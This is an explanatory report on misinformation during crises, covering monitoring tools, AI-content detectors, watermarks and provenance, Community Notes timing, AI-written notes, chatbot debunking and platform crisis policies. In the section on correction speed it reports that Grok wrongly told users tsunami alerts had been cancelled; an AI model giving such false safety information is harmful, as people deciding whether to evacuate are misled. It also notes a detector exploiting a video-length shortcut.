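Analysts who monitor social media collect posts, look for claims that are spreading, check them, and alert the people who have to respond. Emergency services began doing this to find out what was happening, before they worried much about falsehoods. Police forces and the US Coast Guard have used SMART, the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool, which maps posts and lets users filter them by keyword, place and time. *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics* (2019) draws on interviews with 13 police officers and Coast Guard members who knew the tool. Some had used it to find reports of road closures, for example, which they then investigated.

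A newer version also labels posts as misinformation. In *SMART 2.0*, Hamad, Danala and colleagues (2025) tested it on the riots that followed the Southport attack, after they had ended, using posts from 28 July to 10 August 2024. The trial shows what can go wrong at each step.

The researchers collected only 370 posts from X, because they relied on users who had shared their location. Seven of the posts dated from the day of the attack, when hundreds of accounts on X were already mentioning the false name. A team working during the crisis would have had similar trouble, because X has ended free access to its data and Meta offers access only to public profiles with more than 25,000 followers, which excludes most eyewitnesses. In response to the riots, Full Fact called on platforms to give researchers and regulators better access.

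To spot a spreading claim, an analyst defines categories by keyword and watches a chart of how many posts fell into each over the last two hours. The program also groups words that often occur together, which can reveal a claim nobody thought to search for. In the trial, posts rose from seven on 29 July to 35 the next day. The researchers attribute the rise to the arrest of a man with a knife near a vigil for the victims. Many users wrongly called him a Muslim.

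Checking was the weakest step. The researchers had trained the program on about 10,200 labelled posts about subjects such as weather, traffic and COVID-19. It classified 70 to 78 percent of similar posts correctly, but only 53.7 percent of the Southport posts. After the researchers corrected the labels of 185 posts, half the collection, accuracy rose to 82.7 percent.

The 82.7 percent score is less impressive than it sounds, because about 270 of the 370 posts contained no misinformation. A program that labeled every post as free of misinformation would have scored 73 percent. The score also seems to include the 185 posts whose answers the researchers had just supplied. If the program got all of those right, it got only 65 percent of the others right.

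The corrections also relied on facts that came out later, such as the suspect's religion and birthplace, which nobody outside the investigation could have supplied on the first evening. A program like this can apply a human verdict to thousands of posts, but only after a person has reached it. An alert doesn't require a verdict, so analysts could have told the police within the hour that an unconfirmed name was spreading fast.

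### Three ways to look for AI

If the question is only whether AI made something, software can check in three ways. A statistical detector learns from examples how AI-made and human-made material differ, then scores new items. A watermark reader looks for a hidden signal that the generator put into the picture, sound or text. Software can also read provenance data, a signed record attached to the file that lists which tool made or changed it.

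Statistical detectors can score any content, including output from generators whose makers do not cooperate, but the scores are only estimates of whether it is AI-generated. Watermarks and provenance data are much stronger evidence, but only if the generator adds them and they are still intact when someone checks.

### Detectors and crisis video

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test set, RA-Bench, from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and similar events. They gave nine AI video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description, and produced 16,056 fake clips that continue from a real picture, much as someone might animate a news photograph.

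The first tests on RA-Bench covered seven conventional detectors, which look for traces that generators leave in single frames or in the movement between them. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing scores 50 percent. The seven had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 percent on earlier public test sets, but on RA-Bench they averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 percent, depending on the generator. When set to wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of real clips, they caught between 2.8 and 7.5 percent of the fakes on average.

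General-purpose AI models did somewhat better when asked whether a clip was real. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4 percent, which is the average of its success rates on real and fake clips. GPT-5.5 labelled almost every clip real and caught less than 5 percent of the fakes. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, though video generators have also improved.

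Two versions of Skyra, a model trained to spot AI video, had the highest balanced accuracies, at 68.5 and 69.5 percent, but much of that came from a shortcut. In Skyra's training data, a length of exactly five seconds was associated with one of the two answers, real or AI-generated, and the model had apparently learned to rely on it. When the researchers replaced the time labels with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, their balanced accuracies fell to about 54 and 55 percent.

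Models trained to spot AI video catch fewer fakes when the generator starts from a real picture. They caught 70.5 percent of one generator's clips made from a written description alone, 42.7 percent when the generator also had a real first frame, and 28.3 percent when it had real first and last frames.

Liang and colleagues then imitated what happens to a clip as people share it, using 150 of the real clips and their fakes. The table shows the average share of fakes that the specially trained models detected.

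| What happened to the clip | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% |
| Re-encoding, as when someone uploads it | 29.9% |
| Re-encoding and an added news badge | 14.0% |
| Re-encoding and half the resolution | 7.9% |
| All of these, and a cut to eight frames a second | 1.4% |

The last row is a harsh test, since few platforms show video at eight frames a second. The 7.9 percent is probably closer to what happens with a clip that has passed through a few phones. The badge result is the oddest, because adding the badge halved the catch rate without changing the scene. The models seem to have treated the look of a news broadcast as evidence that the clip was real. In the harshest condition, they labelled nearly all clips real, both genuine and fake.

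People did better than most of the software, but not well enough to rely on. Twenty reviewers recognised 60.3 percent of the fakes and wrongly called 22.8 percent of the real clips AI-generated. They recognised only 40.7 percent of the fakes made by Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator. Software was also least helpful on the fakes that people found hardest to recognise. Gemini's balanced accuracy fell to about 55 percent on the 633 fakes that all five assigned reviewers judged real.

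The reviewers and detectors saw silent clips without the captions and account names that often reveal a fake. The study also tested research models rather than the commercial services that many newsrooms use, so it doesn't show how well those services work.

### Detectors and short disaster posts

Responders read text posts as well as watch video. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, people posted their addresses online to ask for rescue, and researchers have since built programs that find such requests automatically. A false request could send a rescue boat to an empty house.

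Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether detectors can tell AI-written disaster posts from human ones. They took 3,000 real posts about nine disasters between 2012 and 2017 and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small AI model that anyone can download, to make three more versions of each. In the first, the model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. In the second, it wrote a new post from the facts in the original. The third was the second version with fear, sadness, anger or hope added.

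Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model had AUCs between 40.2 and 51.7 percent, and most scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, reached 52.1 percent. At its normal setting, it flagged 39.0 percent of the AI posts and 37.8 percent of the human ones. The researchers then used posts from other disasters to reset each detector to keep false alarms near 5 percent. With those settings, the best of the fourteen detected 3.6 percent of the AI posts.

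The main difficulty is that the posts are short. The human posts averaged about 15 words, which leaves little room for a writing style to show. In 7 percent of the sets, the post that AI wrote from the facts was word for word the same as the proofread human post, so no detector could tell them apart.

Zhou and Zhan retrained OSM-Det on disaster posts, which raised its AUC to 81.7 percent, but they found that part of the gain came from how they had prepared the data. When they removed user names from the AI posts, they left a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet, in 10.8 percent of them and in none of the human posts. A simple program using only seven surface features, including the stray "RT", hashtags and length, was better than the retrained detector at separating the original posts from AI posts written from facts. With most of those features removed, the detector's AUC on that comparison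 fell from 73.3 to 59.4 percent. This is a good reason to distrust high scores from studies that did not check for such flaws.

Light AI proofreading made little difference to how often detectors wrongly flagged human posts. This matters because a survivor who uses AI to tidy up a plea for help should not be mistaken for a machine. In the six setups that Zhou and Zhan report in detail, the largest increase in false flags was from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the AI left 52 percent of the posts unchanged and small edits would hardly affect detectors this weak anyway. The study did not test heavier help, such as translation.

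Adding emotion to the AI-generated posts usually made them harder to detect. The share caught by one detector fell from 3.0 to 1.1 percent, so a fabricated cry for help may be even less likely to be flagged than an unemotional false report.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would mislead people who took its flags as verdicts. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. Of 1,000 posts about a flood, 80 are AI-made and 920 are not. A detector catches 90 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It therefore flags 72 AI posts and 92 genuine ones, and the share of its flags that are right is

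72 / (72 + 92) ≈ 0.44

More than half the alarms are false because genuine posts far outnumber fakes. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 percent of genuine posts, it would raise about nine false alarms, and 89 percent of its flags would be right. At its actual rates on its normal setting, OSM-Det would flag about 31 of the same 1,000 posts correctly and 348 wrongly. About 8 percent of its flags would be right, no better than picking posts at random.

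The imaginary detector would still help a team decide what to check first. A team that read only the 164 flagged posts would find 72 of the 80 fakes and skip 836 posts. Using the detector as an automatic filter would be dangerous, because it would remove 92 genuine posts, some of which might be calls for help. Zhou and Zhan likewise advise against using text detectors as gatekeepers.

A single score from an AI detector also calls for caution. After a flash flood struck the border region between Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, Lead Stories, a US fact-checking site, reported that an online detector had rated one video 97.2 percent likely to be AI-generated. That figure is the tool's own score, and it does not mean that 97 of every 100 such verdicts are right. Lead Stories sensibly used the score alongside other evidence, pointing to visible glitches in the video.

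### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark settled another Nepal case quickly. On 27 August, Facebook and Instagram users shared two pictures that supposedly showed a town before and after the flood. The next day Thompson, also of Lead Stories, uploaded them to OpenAI's Verify tool, first together and then separately. Each time the tool found SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. Time stamps on the archived pages suggest the first result came about 15 minutes after someone saved a copy of the Facebook post.

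OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to its images only in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Before that, its images carried provenance data in the C2PA format, the industry standard. This data can record which tool made a file and when, and news organisations and camera makers also use it to certify genuine pictures. But it is stored separately from the image's pixels, so a screenshot or an upload can remove it.

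The SynthID watermark survives many screenshots and light edits, though heavy cropping or compression can destroy it. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that internet users have made tools that supposedly remove it. OpenAI's detection tool looks for watermarks from OpenAI's products, and Google's Gemini can check for Google's, so a fact-checker may have to try several tools. If none of them finds a watermark, the picture could still be AI-made.

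Finding a mark doesn't prove that a file is fake, either. According to OpenAI, a mark shows that one of its tools processed the file, but not how much the tool changed. A genuine photograph brightened with ChatGPT could carry the same mark as a fake one, and people could cite the mark to dismiss real evidence.

Text is the hardest material to watermark. In the EU, ChatGPT now slightly adjusts its random choices between words to form a pattern that a matching detector can find. In OpenAI's tests at the standard strength, with false alarms held to 1 percent, detection rates ranged from 42.2 percent for Romanian texts to 69.0 percent for Spanish texts. The EU's code of practice does not require a watermark in text shorter than about 150 English words. The disaster posts in CrisisFake were about a tenth of that length, so text watermarks will rarely help identify such posts.

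### Which generators leave no mark

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) tested 50 image systems and found a machine-readable watermark in the output of only 19, or 38 percent. Nearly all the companies that built and ran their own models added one. Most of the systems with no detected watermark were services built on other companies' models, including many that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs.

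The count is probably out of date, because the law has changed. The EU has required labels on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026). That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to say how many companies have met it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested thirteen companies, including Google, Midjourney and Grok, and found that their tools needed work. Some of the companies had promised to watermark only after the EU and California laws took effect.

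The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many makers of AI tools have little incentive to mark their output. Even OpenAI does not mark images that developers generate with some of its older models, or ChatGPT's text outside the EU. Pictures made before a company adopted watermarks will also keep circulating without them.

Marks identifying AI-generated images help the public only if platforms detect them. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that in a March 2026 audit, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

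### Place, time and source

Investigators can often expose a fake picture without knowing how it was made. They check what place it shows, when it first appeared and who first posted it.

They check the location by comparing landmarks and terrain with maps, satellite images and street photographs. The Instagram version of the Nepal pictures named the town Trishuli Bazaar. Thompson found that the real town stands on a heavily built-up floodplain inside a bend of the river, and that the pictures looked nothing like it. The Facebook post named no town, so she had nothing to compare its pictures with. This check would also be weak against clips like those in RA-Bench, because a fake made from a real photograph shows the right place.

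To check when a video was made, verifiers look for earlier copies. Thompson found that a video said to show an F-16 fighter jet bombing a dam and causing the flood had been online since May 2026, three months before the disaster. Early copies carried an AI watermark. This check can't catch a newly generated fake, because it has no earlier copies.

To check the source, they trace the first account to post the material and consider what it was for. Another video appeared to show the bodies of women drowned in Nepal. Thompson traced it to an Instagram post of 3 July 2026 and found that the women were alive and acting. People had already passed it off as footage of floods in the Indian state of Assam that July. No AI detector or watermark reader would have exposed it, because the camera recorded real people. Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* found a similar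 mixture of AI clips and real flood footage from other countries.

These methods depend on having other material to compare, and in some wars there is now less of it. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises the Columbia Journalism Review's interviews with investigators, including Alison Killing of the Financial Times, who said that far less footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Google briefly let Google Earth users generate fake satellite views, then withdrew the feature after criticism.

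Small alterations to real images are another problem. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, described images that are genuine except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Checks of the place and time would find nothing wrong, and a detector that scores the whole picture could easily miss the change. Van Ess thinks investigators who rely only on detectors, or only on traditional detective work, will probably fail.

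Cost also slows the work. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. Some newsrooms are also cutting the teams that do this work, and the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit.

Skilled teams can also disagree when no AI is involved. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, news organisations studied the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press later amended its analysis when new videos appeared, CNN added an editor's note, and the New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

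## Do corrections reach people in time?

Corrections usually arrive after most of a false post's audience has seen it. On X, a crowd note roughly halves further reposting, but about three quarters of reposts typically happen before the note appears. AI programs now write many of the notes, which speeds up the writing, but human raters still have to approve each one. Nobody has published a test of AI-written notes in the first hours of a crisis.

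### How X publishes a note

At first, only members of X's Community Notes programme can see a crowd note, which usually links to a source. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone once raters with differing viewpoints agree that it is helpful.

X's Community Notes began as a pilot in 2021, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since launched versions based on X's formula, but only X releases its notes and ratings, so nearly all the research is about X.

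Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the formula. It predicts each rating as

rating ≈ μ + g + s + v × w

where μ is the average rating, g the rater's general generosity, v the rater's viewpoint, w the note's viewpoint and s the note's score. A computer finds the values that best fit millions of past ratings. The viewpoint scale closely follows left and right in politics. If only one side likes a note, the product v × w accounts for its high ratings and s stays low. X publishes a note when s reaches 0.40, provided that w is not too extreme and the note passes a few other checks.

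Agreement takes time because the formula also lowers the score of any note with few ratings. If k is the number of ratings and m is the average amount left in each rating after subtracting the other terms, then

s ≈ m × k / (k + 9)

A note with an m of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an m of 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had high enough ratings on average but too few of them. Among the older ones, 44 percent received no more ratings from established raters after their first day. Even a popular note waits about an hour while X processes its ratings and holds it in preview.

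Most proposed notes never appear. X showed 11.3 percent of them in data from 2023, and Laprevotte's more recent figure is about 9 percent. *Beyond the Crowd*, a 2025 study, found that 87.9 percent of health notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Some of the missing notes are wrong or unnecessary, so the low share is partly the system working as intended. But it also means that readers never saw many of the notes that Brookings counted during the Iran war.

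### What a note does to resharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them, or 16.9 percent. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never showed one themselves.

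After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than the comparison predicted. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only 11.6 percent, because most reposts came before the note. Reposts after the note would have made up about a quarter of the predicted total (11.6 / 46.1 ≈ 0.25). The same calculation for views gives 41 percent, so more than half the views had also happened before the note appeared.

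| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Slaughter and colleagues warn that the differences between these rows may have causes other than timing, since posts that get a note quickly differ from those that get one slowly. Notes that raised concerns about altered media were associated with some of the largest reductions, which is encouraging for correcting AI fakes.

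Other estimates of the effect are similar or larger. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) compared posts whose notes had just passed the threshold with posts whose notes had narrowly missed it, and found that a note cut retweets by 49 percent. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) put the cut at 62 percent over the first 12 hours after the note, revised to 61.2 percent in the version published in 2026. They also found that people were more likely to delete a post once it carried a note. A note can also cost them income from X.

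These studies measure sharing, but people may stop sharing a claim and still believe it. They also cover only posts that received a note. Readers may trust a false post more because it has no note, and X's public data cannot show how often that happens.

### How fast a post's audience disappears

The widely repeated finding that notes appear after about 80 percent of a post's engagement comes from Renault and colleagues and is based on retweets in 2023. Notes took 15.5 hours on average to appear. Among posts with a proposed note but no visible one, half the retweets came in the first five hours and 80 percent within 16 hours. Views may be spread over a longer period.

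A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a delay costs. If new engagement halves every h hours, the share already gone at time t is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

Beaty (2025) writes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the median half-life of engagement on viral posts can be under two hours, but names no study. With a half-life of two hours, 80 percent of engagement is over after about 4.6 hours. The closest measurement is in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which tracked the views of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6. These were ordinary tweets rather than viral posts, though, and in a larger sample collected for the same study, the median tweet had seven views after half an hour.

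Posts that attract notes last longer, as the table shows. The last two columns apply the formula to each half-life.

| Half-life | What it describes | 80% gone after | Gone after 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.5 minutes | Views of ordinary tweets (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 3.1 hours | over 99.9% |
| 2 hours | Engagement with viral posts, no study named (Beaty) | 4.6 hours | 99.4% |
| 5 hours | Retweets of posts with a proposed note (Renault and colleagues) | 11.6 hours | 87.5% |
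| 6.25 hours | Reposts of posts with a visible note (Chuai and colleagues) | 14.5 hours | 81% |

A two-hour half-life is too short for the posts that notes correct. It would leave less than 2 percent of a post's reposts still to come after 12 hours, but Slaughter and colleagues found that notes appearing 12 to 23 hours after a post were associated with a 12.3 percent reduction in its total reposts.

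The model also underestimates how much late corrections can help. A five-hour half-life implies that 80 percent of retweets have happened after 11.6 hours, but Renault and colleagues measured 16 hours. Retweeting falls quickly at first and then more slowly than the formula predicts.

Crisis rumours may fade faster. In the news stories that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, most retweets of an unverified rumour came within minutes. But a false claim can keep spreading after any single post fades, because people post it again. X now automatically copies a Community Note to other posts with the same image or link, which should help most with recycled footage that many accounts post separately.

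### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. People still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these programs, which X's own Community Notes team built and runs. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X showed. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60 percent of the time. The number of notes shown each day grew by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived.

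The team is reporting on its own product, but X's public data allows outsiders to check most of the counts. The program's speed is also limited because it receives a post only after users have asked for a note or otherwise signalled doubt. In the broadest feed, the median post was already about three hours old by then.

Writing notes faster shortens only part of the delay. In *Beyond the Crowd*, health-related posts got their first note after a median of 10.4 hours, and the verdict from raters took another 7.2 hours. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, about 86 percent would happen within those 17.6 hours, before the note appeared. Cutting the writing time to zero with AI would lower that share to 55 percent, because the verdict would still take 7.2 hours. *Better with Experience* (2026) gives median waits of six to seven hours for a health note and another six to seven for the verdict.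 Writing seems to have become faster while rating has not, although the two studies used different samples.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran the first independent field test of AI-written notes on X. Over three months from November 2025, their program wrote 1,614 notes, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

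*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking across the whole platform, where 14.1 percent of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0 percent of human notes. This is probably because people can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see, while AI programs get posts that users have already questioned.

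De and colleagues mainly studied Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An AI model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model rewrites it. The drafts improved with feedback, but only 1.8 percent became helpful notes, and those that reached a verdict took longer than other notes. The median collaborative note had five raters, and Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for publication at ten. Most people who rated a first version did not return for the second. This looks like the wrong design for a crisis, because every revision requires more time from people who are already too few.

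None of these studies checked the AI notes against the facts, so they give no true error rate. Raters' objections are the closest substitute. X's raters judged 1.1 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1 percent of the human notes. They marked notes as incorrect at similar rates, in 24.0 percent of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human notes. They marked AI notes as unnecessary more often, partly because the program took jokes literally.

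### Publishing by precedent

To address the rating delay, Laprevotte proposed in November 2026 that X publish a note once the evidence from the note's raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including how much support and opposition came from each side. The note would also have to still qualify after one hypothetical rating against it was added.

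Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670. Where both published the same note, the rule would have done so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because X took days to publish some notes.

For a typical note the gain is small. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, a note that appears after 14.1 hours instead of 15 comes before 21 percent of the reposts instead of 19 percent. Notes that X now delays for days would gain much more.

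The rule also makes mistakes easier to publish. About a third of the extra notes it published early would no longer have qualified once all the ratings were in. Five established accounts working together could push through 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0 percent under X's formula. That is a serious weakness during a war, when organised groups have strong reasons to manipulate notes. A single account, however, would find it much harder to block a note than under X's formula. A replay can't show how people would have rated a note after it went public.

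### Ordinary days and breaking events

The main studies of notes cover long periods and mix crises with other topics. Renault and colleagues' data includes posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Laprevotte's covers the Bondi attack and the Iran war, but neither study reports how quickly notes appeared during those events. The best evidence on the accuracy of notes in a crisis comes from the pandemic. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that rated 97 percent of the COVID-19 notes it examined entirely accurate, but people have months to find good sources in a pandemic.

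AI writers may do worse in the first hours. X's program doesn't write a note when it can't find adequate sources, and there are few during an information gap. When a note claims that a picture comes from another event, the program also requires a source containing the same picture. That works for recycled footage but not for newly generated fakes. Li and Bakker's program had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker expect people to handle fast-moving events better, and Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on them. Anyone could test this with X's public data by timing the notes on posts from the first day of a recent attack.

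The speed of a correction matters most when people have to act quickly. According to Beaty, AI-generated videos of giant waves appeared within minutes of a tsunami alert around the Pacific in July 2025, and Grok wrongly told users that authorities had cancelled the alerts. A correction 15 hours later would have been too late to help someone deciding whether to leave the coast.

AI-written notes also create a risk of circular evidence. X's program uses versions of Grok, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok's posts. Grok in turn cites notes, as it did under the fake video of a destroyed airport. That helped because the note was right, but a wrong note could spread the same way.

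### Professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers are usually slower than the crowd. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check appeared four days after the false story first appeared. By then, a post has already received almost all of its reposts. Fact-checks during crises can be much quicker. Lead Stories tested the fake pictures of the Nepal flood a day after people shared them.

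Crowd notes are faster than professional fact-checks but often cite them when a false claim returns. In *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 experiment on claims about homelessness, crowd fact-checks lowered people's confidence in false claims as much as expert ones did. If that holds in a crisis, speed and coverage matter more than who writes the correction. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 in favour of crowd notes, but according to Laprevotte it publishes only 6 percent of the notes users propose.

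### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can answer as soon as someone asks, without waiting for raters. In the best-known experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot known as DebunkBot replied to those reasons with evidence. Rani and colleagues report that belief fell by 22 percent and describe the effect as durable. A follow-up study, *Just the Facts* (2026), included a version of the chatbot that had to persuade people without counterevidence or reasoned argument, and the effect disappeared.

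Debunking conversations with AI depend on having facts, and most of the theories in this research, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, are decades old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) is the most direct test on new events. In two experiments, American adults described their suspicions about a current event. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a debunking conversation with a chatbot, a plain list of the known facts or a chat about something else. The paper concludes that AI conversations could counter new conspiracy theories in real time. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and someone who has just reposted a false claim may not want to. The experiments also needed established facts, which may not exist in the first hour after a disaster or attack.

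Chatbots may also leave people less able to judge for themselves. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people classify news headlines with pictures as real or fake, with and without a chatbot's help. Accuracy rose by 21 percent with help, but by the fourth week, people's accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3 percent from its starting level. The size of the decline is uncertain because the sample was small and each person judged only four new items alone per session.

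The researchers had also removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them. The 21 percent gain therefore covers only items the chatbot judged correctly. If those six had stayed in, the chatbot would have argued for the wrong answer on some of them.

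## What have platforms' crisis rules, labels and payment rules achieved?

Platforms have sometimes limited false posts within hours of a crisis, but in the best-documented cases they acted late or missed the post. Most of the detail concerns Meta, because its Oversight Board publishes what it learns. The Board's members come from outside Meta and can overrule it on individual posts, but Meta can reject their wider recommendations. X now stops paying some accounts that post AI fakes of war. X did not answer when a news agency asked how many accounts had lost payments.

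### Twitter's crisis policy

Twitter introduced a "crisis misinformation policy" on 19 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Klepper (2022) reports that Twitter would stop recommending posts with misleading claims about the invasion, such as false allegations of war crimes, and would add warnings to debunked claims. The Record reports that Twitter would also disable likes and retweets on such posts, and that it planned to extend the policy to natural disasters and public health emergencies.

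Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Czopek (2023), in *How Elon Musk ditched Twitter's safeguards and primed X to spread misinformation*, lists the changes that followed. Within about a month, Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation. In April 2023 it removed the labels that identified state-controlled accounts, and in July it began sharing revenue with account holders according to the engagement they attract.

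After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, X announced its "highest level" of crisis response. It relied partly on crowd-written notes, which leave a false post in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *X promises ‘highest level’ response on posts about Israel-Hamas war* (2023). X still promised on its help pages to limit misleading posts that could cause immediate and severe harm, but did not explain which posts qualified.

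Czopek cites a NewsGuard analysis of the 250 most popular posts that promoted one of ten false or unsupported claims in the first week of that war. Accounts that paid X for a blue check mark posted 186 of them (74 percent), and 79 of the 250 carried a crowd note. X already gave paying accounts priority in its recommendations, so they may have posted most of the popular accurate posts too. The 74 percent figure therefore doesn't show that payment encouraged falsehoods.

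### Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol

A crisis protocol is a set of measures that a platform or government prepares in advance and activates during a crisis. Meta announced its own in August 2022, after the Oversight Board called for one in its decision on Donald Trump's suspension. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes the aim of responding quickly and consistently to risks of imminent harm, but does not list the conditions for activation. Meta (2023) declined to publish the protocol as a separate policy, arguing that it only guides how staff use existing rules.

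Meta has disclosed some of the signals it watches. Its *How we assess and prepare for global risks* (2024) lists public reports, trends in posts, its own intelligence assessments and warnings from "trusted partners", outside organisations that alert it to dangerous content. Staff also consider whether user reports are rising and whether the usual detection tools are sufficient. No combination of these signals activates the protocol automatically, so people decide each time.

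Once they do, Meta can combine measures from different parts of its rules. It can declare a country or city a temporary high-risk location and remove calls to bring weapons there. It can also open an operations centre, where specialists from different departments monitor events together. Meta can take both steps without the protocol.

Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) describes further temporary measures. The company can show borderline posts to fewer people, limit how often users forward messages, restrict search suggestions and add links to reliable information. Meta warns that these steps can also restrict harmless or helpful posts. A forwarding limit slows a genuine evacuation notice as much as a rumour about a dam.

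### Late action in the UK riots

Meta activated the protocol in August 2024, during the riots that followed the Southport attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the company then designated the whole UK a high-risk location from 6 to 20 August, starting eight days after the attack and a week after the first riot. The Board dates the end of the violence to 7 August, so only two of the 15 days of extra restrictions overlapped with it. Meta did not open an operations centre.

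The Board examined three posts from before 6 August. One, from 31 July, called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two were the images, probably AI-made, of a giant man chasing Muslims and of Muslim men chasing a toddler. Users reported all three posts, but automated systems judged them acceptable, and nobody at Meta looked at them until the Board took up the case. Meta then removed the first post but defended leaving the images up, and the Board ordered it to remove them.

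One of the three posts had fewer than 1,000 views and the other two had just over 1,000, so they are good evidence of how Meta reviewed posts but weak evidence that its delay made the riots worse. The Board's view that earlier activation would have been more effective is plausible, but the effect would have depended on how well Meta's reviewers recognised violations, and Meta's own policy experts had defended both images.

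Meta's quickest response seems to have started before it activated the protocol. Outside fact-checkers rated as false several posts that misnamed the killer. Meta labeled these posts, stopped recommending them and moved them down in followers' feeds "within hours" of their appearance. The Board did not know what share of the false posts the fact-checkers had reached. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 1,060 posts that five prominent accounts shared on X between 29 July and 5 August, and found a crowd note on only one. All five accounts had spread false information about the riots, but many of the posts may not have needed a note.

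The Board recommended that Meta define conditions that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta replied in a June 2025 update to its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) that it was assessing whether this was feasible. It said it had used a related framework during protests in Türkiye and the fighting between India and Pakistan earlier that year, but gave no results.

### After the Myanmar earthquake

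Facebook also has a tool for natural disasters, the Crisis Response Center, where people can mark themselves safe, ask for help and read news. It opened one after the earthquake in Myanmar on 28 March 2025. *Crisis Response-ability* (2025), by the technology policy organisation What To Fix, reports that the help section contained scams and that the news section featured posts Facebook had elsewhere marked as AI-generated misinformation. Facebook could have kept those posts out by excluding anything it had already marked. The report gives no counts, so it is unclear how much of the page was false.

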